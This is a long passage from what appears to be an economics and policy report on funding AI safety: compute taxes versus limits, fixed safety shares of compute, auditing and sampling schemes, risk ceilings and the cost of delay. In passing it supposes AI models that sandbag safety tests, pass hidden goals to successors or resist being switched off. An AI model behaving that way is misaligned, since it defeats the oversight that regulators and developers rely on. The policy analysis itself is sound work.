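Multiplying the cost of the first 1% by a hundred also assumes that the last 1% costs no more than the first, which is very unlikely. And $1 billion is the cost of removing the risk once, so charging it every year would collect too much.

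If the 2017 figure were right, there would be little need for a tax. Removing 1% of a 5% risk is worth about $320 billion to Americans on Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, so any government should immediately pay $10 million for it. The carbon comparison also fails because a company that pays to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide cancels out a tonne of its emissions, while one that pays for an unsuccessful safety project offsets nothing.

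### Where the comparison with carbon breaks down

A carbon tax suits a problem with millions of polluters. No regulator could inspect every car and boiler, but a tax can cover all of them and let each driver decide whether a journey is worth it. Only a few companies train the most powerful AI models. A regulator could examine each company, and would learn more from its test results than from its chip purchases.

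A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but the danger from AI is probably concentrated in the most capable models. The first developer to build a model that can design a pathogen creates a new risk, while the tenth adds less risk but still some, because a leak is more likely when ten companies have such a model. A charge could reflect this if it applied only to models near or beyond the current frontier and rose the further they were beyond it, but officials would have to keep updating the threshold.

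Timing is the most important difference between a carbon price and a charge on AI. A government that sets its carbon price too low for five years can raise it in the sixth, because those five years add only a little to the stock of gas that built up over two centuries. If the charge on AI is too low and a single irreversible catastrophe follows, raising the charge later can't undo it. The government also can't wait and bill the developer for the damage, because the developer couldn't pay it.

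### When a limit beats a tax

A government can control an activity by setting its price and letting the quantity adjust, or by limiting the quantity and letting the price adjust. If officials knew everything, the two would give the same result. Martin Weitzman, the economist behind the dismal theorem, showed in 1974 which is better when companies know more about their costs than officials do. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) summarises his result as favouring a limit when marginal costs are flat compared with marginal harm, because a small mistake in the price then causes a large mistake in the quantity.

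Suppose each further unit of compute is worth $1 million less to developers than the one before. Officials set a tax or a limit that looks right, but each unit turns out to be worth $6 million more than they thought. Developers buy six extra units under the tax and none under the limit. The best number of extra units is somewhere in between, and depends on how quickly the harm from each further unit grows.

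| Each further unit does more harm than the last by | Best increase | Loss under the tax | Loss under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.33 million | 4.5 units | $1.5 million | $13.5 million |
| $3 million | 1.5 units | $40.5 million | $4.5 million |

In general, the tax does better than the limit by an average of σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c², where b is how fast the harm per unit rises, c is how fast the value per unit falls, and σ² is the variance of the officials' error. The limit is better when b is larger than c.

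Climate change is close to the first row, which favours a tax, because one year's emissions barely change the total in the atmosphere and each tonne does about as much harm as the last. AI would be an extreme version of the second row if models were harmless up to some level of ability and uncontrollable above it. Developers who found compute more profitable than expected would then pay the tax and build models above that level.

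The argument for a firm limit is weaker if nobody knows where the danger begins. If it could begin anywhere in a wide range, the expected harm rises gradually, and a limit may be set far too high or too low. A limit on training compute also becomes less strict in effect as methods improve. A government could set a firm limit where it is confident of danger and impose a charge below that level.

### Developers who expect less harm

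Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes also fall short because developers may honestly believe their products are safer than the regulator thinks. Their model has one developer and two periods. The developer can release an AI system to everyone or first try it on some users, and a trial may reveal how harmful the system is.

A tax on actual harm, charged afterwards, works only when the regulator and the developer agree about the risk. For example, a system might be worth $5 billion to its users, while the regulator expects it to do $8 billion of harm to others and the developer expects $2 billion. The developer would then expect a tax bill of $2 billion and release the system, even though the regulator expects it to do more harm than good.

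Charging $8 billion in advance would stop that release. In the paper's equations, an advance charge based on the regulator's estimate can lead a developer that suffers none of the harm to make the right decision after a trial. But an optimistic developer would still try the system on too many people during the trial, because it expects good news and large profits later. Correcting this requires a higher tax on more optimistic developers, which gives all developers a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

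Their solution is closer to a limit than to a tax. The regulator either allows release or requires a trial on a restricted group, and then uses the trial's results to approve the system or withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. They point to Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of such a trial.

The final decision depends on the regulator's own beliefs, so the solution is only as good as the regulator's judgement. The trials in the model are also most useful when a system can be withdrawn afterwards. It is reasonable to assume this for a chatbot that spreads false rumours, but much less so for an AI system that thieves could copy or that might resist being switched off.

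### Would dearer compute make developers safer?

A tax on compute makes safety work more expensive as well as capability research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model to find out which falls more. Rival developers buy compute at the same price and divide it between performance, which raises their chance of winning a race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts them all. For each developer:

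performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly extra compute helps. The crucial parameter, θ, measures how much harder it gets to make a model safe as the model gets more powerful.

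When the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. For example, suppose a tax halves both uses of compute, α and β are both 0.5, and safety starts at 9. If θ is 2, the benefit of lower performance outweighs the harm from less safety work, and each developer's chance of avoiding disaster rises from 90% to about 93%. If θ is 0.5, it falls to about 88%. Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI, so the model can't be used to predict whether a chip tax would work.

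Subsidies can also backfire. A modest discount for one developer can make a disaster more likely by pushing its rivals to cut corners. A large enough discount can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because the favoured developer no longer has to race. Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model on a computer for many sets of inputs, and did not prove them in general.

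*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the work, concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising. It rates discounts or taxes tied to conduct as more promising, such as cheaper compute for developers that pass a safety audit. The model leaves out how the government uses the revenue. If a chip tax funded research that made safety cheaper for everyone, Jones's idea could help even where a higher price alone would do harm.

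### Most current proposals aim at other harms

Several American politicians want to tax AI, but *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* shows that their proposals mostly address problems other than safety. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia's legislature has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

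Irwin and colleagues recommend studying a token tax, a percentage added to the price of tokens and paid where the customer is. They want it to replace revenue that governments would lose if AI took over paid work. It would apply only to final users, so a developer could train a dangerous model, or use one inside the company, without paying the tax.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable permits for the power used to run AI models, deliberately leaving out training. Efficient companies could sell their spare permits to wasteful ones. The aims are to save energy and help smaller companies compete. In the paper's model, a company uses half as much computation if a permit costs three times as much as the computation itself and doubling the computation halves an AI model's errors.

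The scheme gives each company free permits equal to its volume of computation, multiplied by a standard for power per computation and by an adjustment. A company that doubles its computation therefore gets twice as many permits in later years, so the scheme doesn't fix a total, despite its name. It rewards efficiency but provides none of the protection against catastrophe that makes a limit attractive.

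| Proposal | What it charges for | Main harm it targets | Does it reach a dangerous training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's question | Chips | Extinction | Yes, along with every other use |
| Virginia's tax | Data centres' electricity | Local costs | Only if it happens in Virginia |
| Irwin and colleagues | Tokens sold to final users | Lost jobs and tax revenue | No |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power for running models | Energy use and market concentration | No |

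Bornstein and Bedi also mention a deposit that developers would get back with interest if a model caused no safety problems for a set period. This suits catastrophic risk better because the developer pays before any harm occurs. But a $1 billion deposit would be a weak deterrent against trillions of dollars of damage.

A tax can be easier to pass than a safety law. In the United States, Congress can approve tax bills by a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need a larger majority in the Senate. But unless the law reserves the revenue for safety research, a later Congress can spend it on anything.

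### The case against taxing compute

Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues that computing is not a vice like smoking. AI helps develop medicines, translate languages and solve engineering problems, so a tax that made all of it more expensive would slow growth and weaken American companies. It quotes the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who wrote that taxing AI computing resources "would be like taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They prefer to tax AI services when the final customer buys them.

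The article responds to people who want to slow job losses or replace income tax, and it doesn't discuss catastrophe. Steel mills also produced smoke, and a tax on smoke would have made sense even though steel was valuable. But a chip tax is more like a tax on the steel, because it applies to every use of compute and is only loosely related to how dangerous that use is.

How much the objection matters depends on how much buyers of compute benefit other people. Suppose a 14% tax cuts the cloud companies' $700 billion of investment by a tenth. By the same reasoning as for the carbon tax, the $70 billion of lost investment would cost the companies only about $5 billion in lost value, while the government collected $88 billion. If each dollar of that investment would also have given other people 20 cents of benefit, for example through cheaper medicines, the loss rises by $14 billion, to about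 $19 billion. At the cautious value for American lives, the tax would be worth that cost if the cut in compute lowered the risk by about 0.003 percentage points.

Companies could also move their computing to the country with the lowest tax, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns. If the harm were local, such as a strained water supply, the country with the tax would still be better off. But a catastrophe caused by a model trained abroad would still kill its residents, and the country would have lost both the tax revenue and its power to inspect the developer. Smaller countries also risk retaliation. Irwin and colleagues recall that the United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed its digital companies.

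## Setting a fixed safety share for AI developers

Instead of taxing compute, a government could require developers to use a fixed share of it for safety, or developers could commit to a share voluntarily. Such a rule doesn't require an estimate of the baseline risk or the value of a life. But the amount that goes to safety depends on which total the share applies to, and developers can count ordinary work as safety in many ways.

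### Promises and proposals

OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to Superalignment, a new team set up to find ways of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that about six people familiar with the team's work said it never got close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to their claims, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

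The wording allowed several readings, and one of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose those chips could do 100 units of work a year, and the company's compute then doubled every year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. Twenty units a year would be 5.3% of that total, and five units a year would be 1.3%.

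In 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Those budgets exclude the cost of serving customers. According to Anthropic's figures, which Gan also cites, safety accounted for about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. That week may not be typical, but 6% is far below a third.

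In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 75% estimate of losing control, published *How to pace the US frontier*. It proposes that the law require developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The main aim is to slow the development of more powerful models while letting companies keep earning money. The group would start the safety share at around 5%. The group is confident that strict limits make sense once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030.

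Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a November follow-up on the group's blog, would instead cap capability research at 15% or 20% of compute. In their example, capability research falls from 64% to 19% of compute, and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Research that doesn't improve capability rises only from 4% to 11%, well short of 25%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year, but think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

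In a forum post the same month, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) bases the 25% on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital costs. ECI is Epoch AI's index of AI capability, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd assumes that the danger doubles every five points, so an AI scoring 205 would be about 150 times as dangerous as GPT-6 Astra. Multiplying the $3–6 billion that hackers took from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance by 150 gives $450–900 billion, a range that includes ptd's figure of $700 billion for the damage from the Chernobyl disaster. ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified. The nuclear share is also a poor guide because nuclear plants use safety equipment that engineers already know how to make, whereas much of the money for AI safety would go to looking for methods that may not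 exist.

Companies' newer commitments tend to be fixed sums or procedures. The chip maker Nvidia has pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to safety researchers in Britain (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*, 2026). A fixed sum is easier to check than a percentage, but it doesn't grow with the industry. On September 29 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). In December they agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by the end of the year. By the end of January they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan,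 2026) lists these deadlines. None of these commitments sets a share of spending, and a company could meet them all on a small budget.

### One developer, six sums

The amount a fixed safety share provides depends on which total it is a share of. Suppose the hypothetical developer with $10 billion of compute, of which $6 billion goes to research, also spends $1.5 billion on research salaries and data, has revenue of $12 billion, and had compute worth $2.5 billion a year when it made a promise like OpenAI's.

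| Rule | Calculation | Safety spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| A third of research spending | $7.5 billion ÷ 3 | $2.5 billion |
| 25% of compute | 0.25 × $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 20% of compute | 0.20 × $10 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 20% of the earlier compute, every year | 0.20 × $2.5 billion | $500 million |
| 20% of the earlier compute, spread over four years | 0.05 × $2.5 billion | $125 million |
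| 1% of revenue | 0.01 × $12 billion | $120 million |

The largest sum is about 21 times the smallest. The developer already uses $300 million worth of compute on work that everyone would call safety, so it could adopt either of the last two rules and receive some praise without changing anything it does.

The rules also differ in what they require as the business grows. If the developer buys another $4 billion of compute to serve more customers, the 20% rule requires $800 million more for safety, although the developer's models have not become more dangerous. A rule set at a third of research spending would require no increase. A rule based on revenue would require nothing from a developer that built a dangerous model and used it only internally.

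Research spending is the most sensible total to base the share on if the danger comes from new abilities, because research creates them. But the developer could cut its obligation by $500 million by reclassifying $1.5 billion of projects from "research" to "product development", without changing any of the work. A legal rule would therefore probably have to use total compute, even though harmless growth would then also raise the developer's obligation.

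### Why relabelling is easy

The hypothetical developer can report a safety share of 3% of all compute, or 9% if it counts training on human feedback as safety. Under a 20% rule, it would count that training and still need another $1.1 billion in safety spending. Much of this could come from projects that teach models to follow long instructions, make fewer mistakes in code or admit when they are unsure. The developer could truthfully count these projects as safety because each makes the model a little safer, as well as a better product.

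The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of this kind, and thinks a regulator that knows much less than the developer would find it very hard to draw the line. The 70% share for customers also has a loophole, because a developer could sell access to an outside firm that uses the model to generate training data and sells the data back. The group therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

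A cap on capability research removes a developer's incentive to point out a project's safety benefits. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety, so training on human feedback would use up part of the cap. But a developer close to its cap has a reason to drop projects that improve both, and these may include some of the most useful safety work.

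### Making developers publish

The AI Futures Project would avoid having to separate safety research from capability research by requiring developers to publish everything they do with the safety share. Suppose an improvement to a model costs $100 million of compute and would earn its developer $150 million if rivals didn't know about it. If the developer has to publish it, rivals can copy it, and it earns perhaps $30 million. Disguising this capability research as safety research would therefore lose the developer about $70 million.

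This reasoning is weaker when the share is compulsory. The developer has to spend the $100 million either way, so it will compare the $30 million it would earn from the capability project with what it would earn from real safety work. If safety work would earn only $10 million, the developer will still choose the capability project. Publication makes disguised capability research less attractive, but it also gives the results to every rival, including those abroad.

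The group wants the share to start at 5%, so low that little would be lost even if all of it went to capability research. The government would raise it to perhaps 25% once the published work was advancing safety without advancing capability much. Even then, the group assumes in its calculations that the safety research would speed up capability as much as another 5% of compute would, effectively doubling the 5% openly left for capability research. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's scenario, this would make capability research about 41% faster than the rule is meant to allow.

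Publication also has drawbacks for safety. A developer that fears leaks won't use its newest code and algorithms in experiments it must publish, so its researchers may study systems unlike the ones that matter. Some results are dangerous to publish, such as a record of how a model helped someone design a pathogen. The proposal would let developers withhold some code, for example if it reveals how a model is built, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability gains were made public.

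### Relying on auditors

The AI Futures Project considers a system without compulsory publication a serious alternative to its own. Auditors inside the company would check that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the developer would gain by using any capability insights in its main models. The regulator would adjust the required share if the gains were large. This would keep secrets inside the company, but it would require the judgement that publication was meant to make unnecessary.

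The website version of the November proposal, by Dean and Larsen (2026), gives the most detail on how such an audit could work. The developer would log every job with its owner, chips, hours and data. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs, and the developer would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Each report would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the developer says don't improve capability, with larger projects more likely to be drawn.

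Sampling catches large-scale cheating quickly. If a tenth of the compute in that category is capability research, a sample of 30 will include at least one such project 96% of the time. If only 2% is, a single sample will include one 45% of the time, and the samples from four reports combined will include one 91% of the time. Somebody still has to recognise the project as capability research, and the developer has a strong incentive to describe it in terms that don't attract attention.

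Dean and Larsen argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if developers tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the audit could distinguish a developer that uses 64% of its compute for capability research from one that uses 20%, but it couldn't confirm a 5% safety share, because the error could be larger than the share itself.

Auditors also have to look for compute that the developer hasn't disclosed. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any rule for slowing AI development fails if a company can do the forbidden work on hidden chips. Safety shares have the same weakness, since hiding compute used for other work makes the total look smaller and the safety share look larger.

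The arrangements now being made are much looser than this. The companies in the White House accord will hire their own auditors, who have no deadline. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it used credits that OpenAI paid for, according to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The AI's work cost $400,000, which helps explain why an auditor might accept the credits. California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Anthropic reports how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and promises the outside evaluators it plans to host access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

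Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. That is a bigger problem for auditors who must judge how dangerous a model is than for those who count chip-hours, and this difference is one of the better arguments for a fixed share.

### Limiting the risk instead

A developer can meet a spending rule and still be dangerous. Ideally, the AI Futures Project would have the government limit the danger directly. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the existential risk from each developer's work over the coming period. The government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a ceiling.

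The group's example limits each developer's risk to about 1% a month. The group estimates a 75% risk over 18 months at full speed, or about 2.5% per developer per month if spread evenly over three developers. If each stays at 1%, the total risk over 18 months is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42%, close to the 40% the group thinks the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China.

The ceiling limits the risk per month, so the total risk grows the longer the dangerous period lasts. If slower development stretched that period to 30 months, three developers that each stayed at 1% a month would produce a total risk of 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a ceiling of about 0.57%. The group calls 1% enormously high and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Converted to an hourly rate, 1% a month is about 14,000 times that limit,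 and the accident would be far worse.

A risk ceiling gives developers better incentives than a fixed share does. Suppose a developer catches its models trying to pass hidden goals on to their successors. If the law requires only that 25% of compute goes to safety research, a developer that meets the requirement can carry on. Under a ceiling, it would have to withdraw the models or fix them. A ceiling could also allow a developer to move faster if it chose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow. A fixed share slows development most in the early stages, but the group thinks extra time is worth more later, when the risk is higher and AI can help with safety research.

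A monthly ceiling on risk is difficult to apply because it depends on an estimate of that risk. If three assessors put a developer's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 6%, the average is 2.2% and the developer must slow down. If the third assessor is replaced by one who says 0.5%, the average falls below 0.4%. Expert estimates of AI risk differ by more than this, so whoever appoints the assessors largely decides the outcome. Developers would put pressure on the assessors, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A monthly ceiling also gives developers little reason to pay for research that will take years to be useful. A fixed share treats every developer alike, and bribery is easier to detect when the rule is a number that somebody can check.

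Fixing a share before anyone knows how well safety research works may do less harm than it seems. In the cases tested, Gan finds little difference between constant shares chosen without this knowledge and the best constant shares chosen with it, unless safety work also advances capability. Work that does both also makes relabelling easy. In this model, a share that varies over time does better than a constant one. When compute doubles every six months, a 5% share provides twice as much compute after half a year, but knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come.

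### Waiting for a threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes moving compute only once there is evidence of a specific danger. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that work to spreading existing AI to more users, or to research that makes further automation safer.

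A rule that applies only if AI automates its own development costs little if that never happens. It could also make agreement easier, because people who think it will never happen can still accept the rule. IFP wants any policy to target serious and irreversible harms and to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. It thinks that under such a rule, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

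Officials may recognise too late that a developer has crossed the threshold. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, and regulators need a year to agree that the threshold has been crossed, AI will by then be able to complete tasks eight times as long. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the relevant tests, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. Safety teams also need time to grow, and a developer that has never had to account for its compute would have to learn how during an emergency.

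The two groups disagree less than their proposals suggest. The AI Futures Project also ties its strictest shares to a level of capability, and its members disagree about whether to slow development aggressively today. They agree on trying moderate limits now and recommend a trial safety share of 5–20%. A low share now and a higher one after a threshold would give auditors practice without taking much compute from customers. The forum post by ptd proposes roughly this, with a safety share of 25% at a score of 205.

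### The 37% rule from computer security

None of these shares comes from a calculation of how much safety work is worth paying for. The 37% limit that Gordon and Loeb found for computer security at least starts from the expected loss. Call a firm's expected loss M if it spends nothing, and suppose that spending z reduces it to M × e^(−kz), where k measures how well the protection works. The firm should stop when the next dollar saves exactly one dollar:

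k × M × e^(−kz) = 1

Solving for z and dividing by M gives the best spending as a share of the expected loss:

z ÷ M = ln(kM) ÷ kM

Here kM is the amount the first dollar saves. The share peaks at 1 ÷ e, or about 37%, when the first dollar saves $2.72.

| Saving from the first dollar | Best spending as a share of expected loss |
|---|---|
| $1 | 0% |
| $2 | 35% |
| $2.72 | 37% |
| $10 | 23% |
| $100 | 5% |

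Poor protection isn't worth buying, and very good protection is cheap because a little of it removes most of the risk.

Gordon and Loeb proved the limit for two families of curves, including this one. Besides falling returns, they assumed that the firm knows how large its loss would be and that a loss twice as large is twice as bad. The last assumption is reasonable for a stolen customer database but not for a disaster that ruins the firm or kills everyone. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that for some other curves with falling returns, the best level of spending exceeds the limit and can reach half of the expected loss.

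The rule also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the hypothetical developer is worth $300 billion and has a 1% chance this year of causing the disaster that would cost society $103 trillion, including deaths. Its own expected loss is $3 billion, so if it considered only its own losses, it would never spend more than about $1.1 billion. Society's expected loss is $1.03 trillion, which raises the limit to about $380 billion.

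The best amounts for the developer and for society are closer together than their limits. If the first dollar saves the developer $2, it saves society about $690, because society's loss is 343 times as large. On the same curve, the best amount is $1.0 billion for the developer and $9.8 billion for society. The 20% rule would set spending at $2.0 billion, which is twice the developer's best amount but only about a fifth of society's. The $9.8 billion figure assumes that each additional dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk until almost none is left, which is optimistic for AI.

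### Concentrating the cost on the riskiest tasks

Some safety measures use extra compute every time a model performs a task. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If a job needs 100 units of compute and monitoring needs 20 more, monitoring uses about 17% of the total. A developer that adds this overhead to every task could lose customers to a cheaper rival.

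A developer could instead reserve expensive protection for the few tasks that could cause a catastrophe, such as changing the code that trains the next model. Suppose these are 0.1% of all tasks, and handling them safely costs 100 times as much because several specially vetted models check every step. This adds 0.001 × 99, or about 10%, to the total cost. Spending OpenAI's 20% this way would protect 0.2% of tasks.

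The arithmetic holds only if a risky task normally takes as much compute as any other, but training code and long research projects take far more than a question about a recipe. If risky tasks use ten times the average compute, they account for about 1% of the total, and the overhead rises to nearly 100%.

Finding the risky tasks may be harder still. If 1,000 of a million tasks are risky, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 950 risky tasks and 9,990 harmless ones. Treating every flagged task as risky raises the overhead from 10% to 108%, and 50 risky tasks still get through. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the overhead is about 19%. A developer can get closer to the ideal by arranging its work so that only a few known steps can do serious damage, much as a bank lets only a few employees move large sums. That doesn't help if a model can do harm through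 many small actions that each look harmless.

A fixed safety share is also poorly suited to concentrated protection. If a developer cuts its safety overhead from 20% of compute to 10% without adding any risk, its customers get cheaper services and its rivals can copy the method. Under a rule that requires 20%, the developer would have to count some other use of compute as safety.

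## Paying for safety with slower progress or fewer services

A developer that moves compute to safety runs the same chips as before, so its bill may not rise, but its customers get fewer services or its next models arrive later. Gan notes that Anthropic's share filing describes the company delaying releases and limiting who could use new models at first, so that safety measures could keep pace. A safety budget doesn't include such delays and reductions in service, so a decision-maker has to estimate them separately.

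### Counting what people give up

Suppose the hypothetical developer with $10 billion of compute moves $1 billion of it to safety. At present it uses $4 billion to serve customers, who pay $12 billion a year, and $5.7 billion for capability research, including training on human feedback. Suppose also that the value of services and the speed of research both rise with the square root of compute.

If the $1 billion is taken from customer services, the value of those services falls to √(3 ÷ 4), or 87%, of what it was. Customers lose about $1.6 billion a year, or more if many of them would have paid above the current price. If the money is taken from research instead, research slows to 91% of its former speed, so a year's progress takes about five weeks longer. That delay costs about $2 billion if the next models will be worth an extra $20 billion a year to customers.

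An analyst should count either the price of the compute or the value of what it would otherwise have produced, because adding the two would count the same chips twice. Society can also lose less than the developer does, because if the delay sends some customers to a rival, the rival gains most of what the developer loses.

The $20 billion figure is invented, and it matters most. A five-week delay would do little harm if the AI only writes better code, but it would do far more harm if the AI would cure cancer or multiply incomes.

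### How much risk is 10% growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones supposes that advanced AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone when people first use it. The highest risk worth taking depends mainly on how much people gain from getting richer.

| Each doubling of consumption adds to wellbeing | Highest one-time risk worth taking | The same, if AI also halves the death rate |
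|---|---|---|
| As much as the doubling before (log utility, nearly) | 35% | 57% |
| Half as much as the doubling before | 4.9% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the doubling before | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The middle row assumes the same attitude to wealth as Jones's later estimate of the best safety budget. On that row's scale, a year at today's living standard is worth 6, and the whole future without AI is worth 325. With AI, the future is worth about 342 if people survive. The gamble is worth taking only if the chance of survival is at least 325 ÷ 342, which allows a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise the value only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%, because rich people gain little from extra consumption.

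Longer lives don't lose value in this way. If AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, the future is worth about 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. A person who would have died of cancer gains years of life, which is also what the gamble puts at risk.

In slides from 2025, Jones rounds the answers to 33%, "2% or less" and 25%. The 33% comes from a simpler version in which society faces a 1% risk of extinction in every year that it uses AI. With log utility, society should use AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich. The total risk is then 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society shouldn't start using AI. Jones describes both yearly risks as "completely made up", so the 33% isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

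Log utility also implies that if AI brought infinite consumption, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking, which Jones finds unappealing. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly finds that the choice depends on the utility function. With realistic risk aversion, the planner in its model may prefer to do without the technology if the danger can't be removed, and this reverses only if wellbeing rises without limit.

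Giving more weight to future people lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, because extinction then counts as a greater loss. But it can raise the acceptable risk if AI lengthens lives. In one of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born every year, and AI doubles how long they live. The population eventually doubles, so someone who simply adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept a 50% risk of extinction. Many people would see that as a reason not to add up wellbeing this way.

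### The cost of a year's delay

Jones points out that it may be best to delay AI until nobody can lower the risk any further, and then apply his calculation. He doesn't calculate the loss from waiting, but his equations provide a way to do so. During a one-year delay, growth stays at 2% and the death rate at 1%. The next table shows how much of a one-time 1% risk a year's delay would have to remove to be worthwhile.

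| Each doubling of consumption adds to wellbeing | If AI doesn't affect the death rate | If AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| As much as the doubling before | 0.7 percentage points | More than the whole 1% |
| Half as much as the doubling before | 0.18 percentage points | 0.64 percentage points |
| A quarter as much as the doubling before | 0.09 percentage points | 0.57 percentage points |

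Except for people who gain a great deal from extra wealth, most of the harm from delay comes from better medicine arriving later. If AI would halve the death rate, about 0.5% of the population would die during a one-year delay who would otherwise have lived, so the delay has to lower the risk by at least about 0.5 percentage points. At the superforecasters' median risk estimate of 0.38%, a year's delay wouldn't be worthwhile in any row of the right-hand column, even if it made AI perfectly safe. Reducing the risk from 75% to 40%, as in the AI Futures Project's example, would justify a delay of many years.

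The figures in the right-hand column are probably too high. They are based on deaths halving on the day people start using AI, but new drugs need trials, factories and doctors. Delaying the most powerful models would also leave existing ones available for medical research. A government that wants to slow AI should still estimate how many deaths the delay would cause, just as it would for a rule that held up a vaccine.

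### Dividing one developer's compute

In Jones's model, society can only use AI or not use it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the choice facing a regulator of one leading developer. At full speed, the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Gan follows the developer through the 18 months of the AI Futures Project's scenario, which ends when AI outperforms top experts. The developer's compute doubles every six months, and better models speed up research, so progress accelerates.

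The catastrophe is a permanent loss of control over AI. At each moment, the danger is:

danger per month = (risk per month + risk per capability step × speed) × e^(−S)

The risk per month comes from having a dangerous model in use, and it adds up for as long as the developer stays at that capability level. The risk per capability step comes from training a stronger model, however long the step takes. S is safety knowledge, and an increase of 0.69 halves both risks from then on. H is the total of both risks over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the main scenario H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

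Extra safety compute builds S faster, but with diminishing returns. Half of what the developer learns about safety comes from sources that need no special compute, such as monitoring models that customers already use. The other half rises with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The regulator tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could catch up in about a year.

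If the increase in the safety share comes entirely from customers' share at a constant rate, customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%. The value of their services falls to √(35.2 ÷ 45), or 88.5%, of its original level, which is the lowest the limit allows. The safety share rises to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%.

### When customers should pay

The regulator could take some of the compute from capability research instead. This would delay every later capability, so safety knowledge would have more time to build up before the most dangerous models exist. But the developer would also spend longer at each dangerous level, and customers would wait longer for better models.

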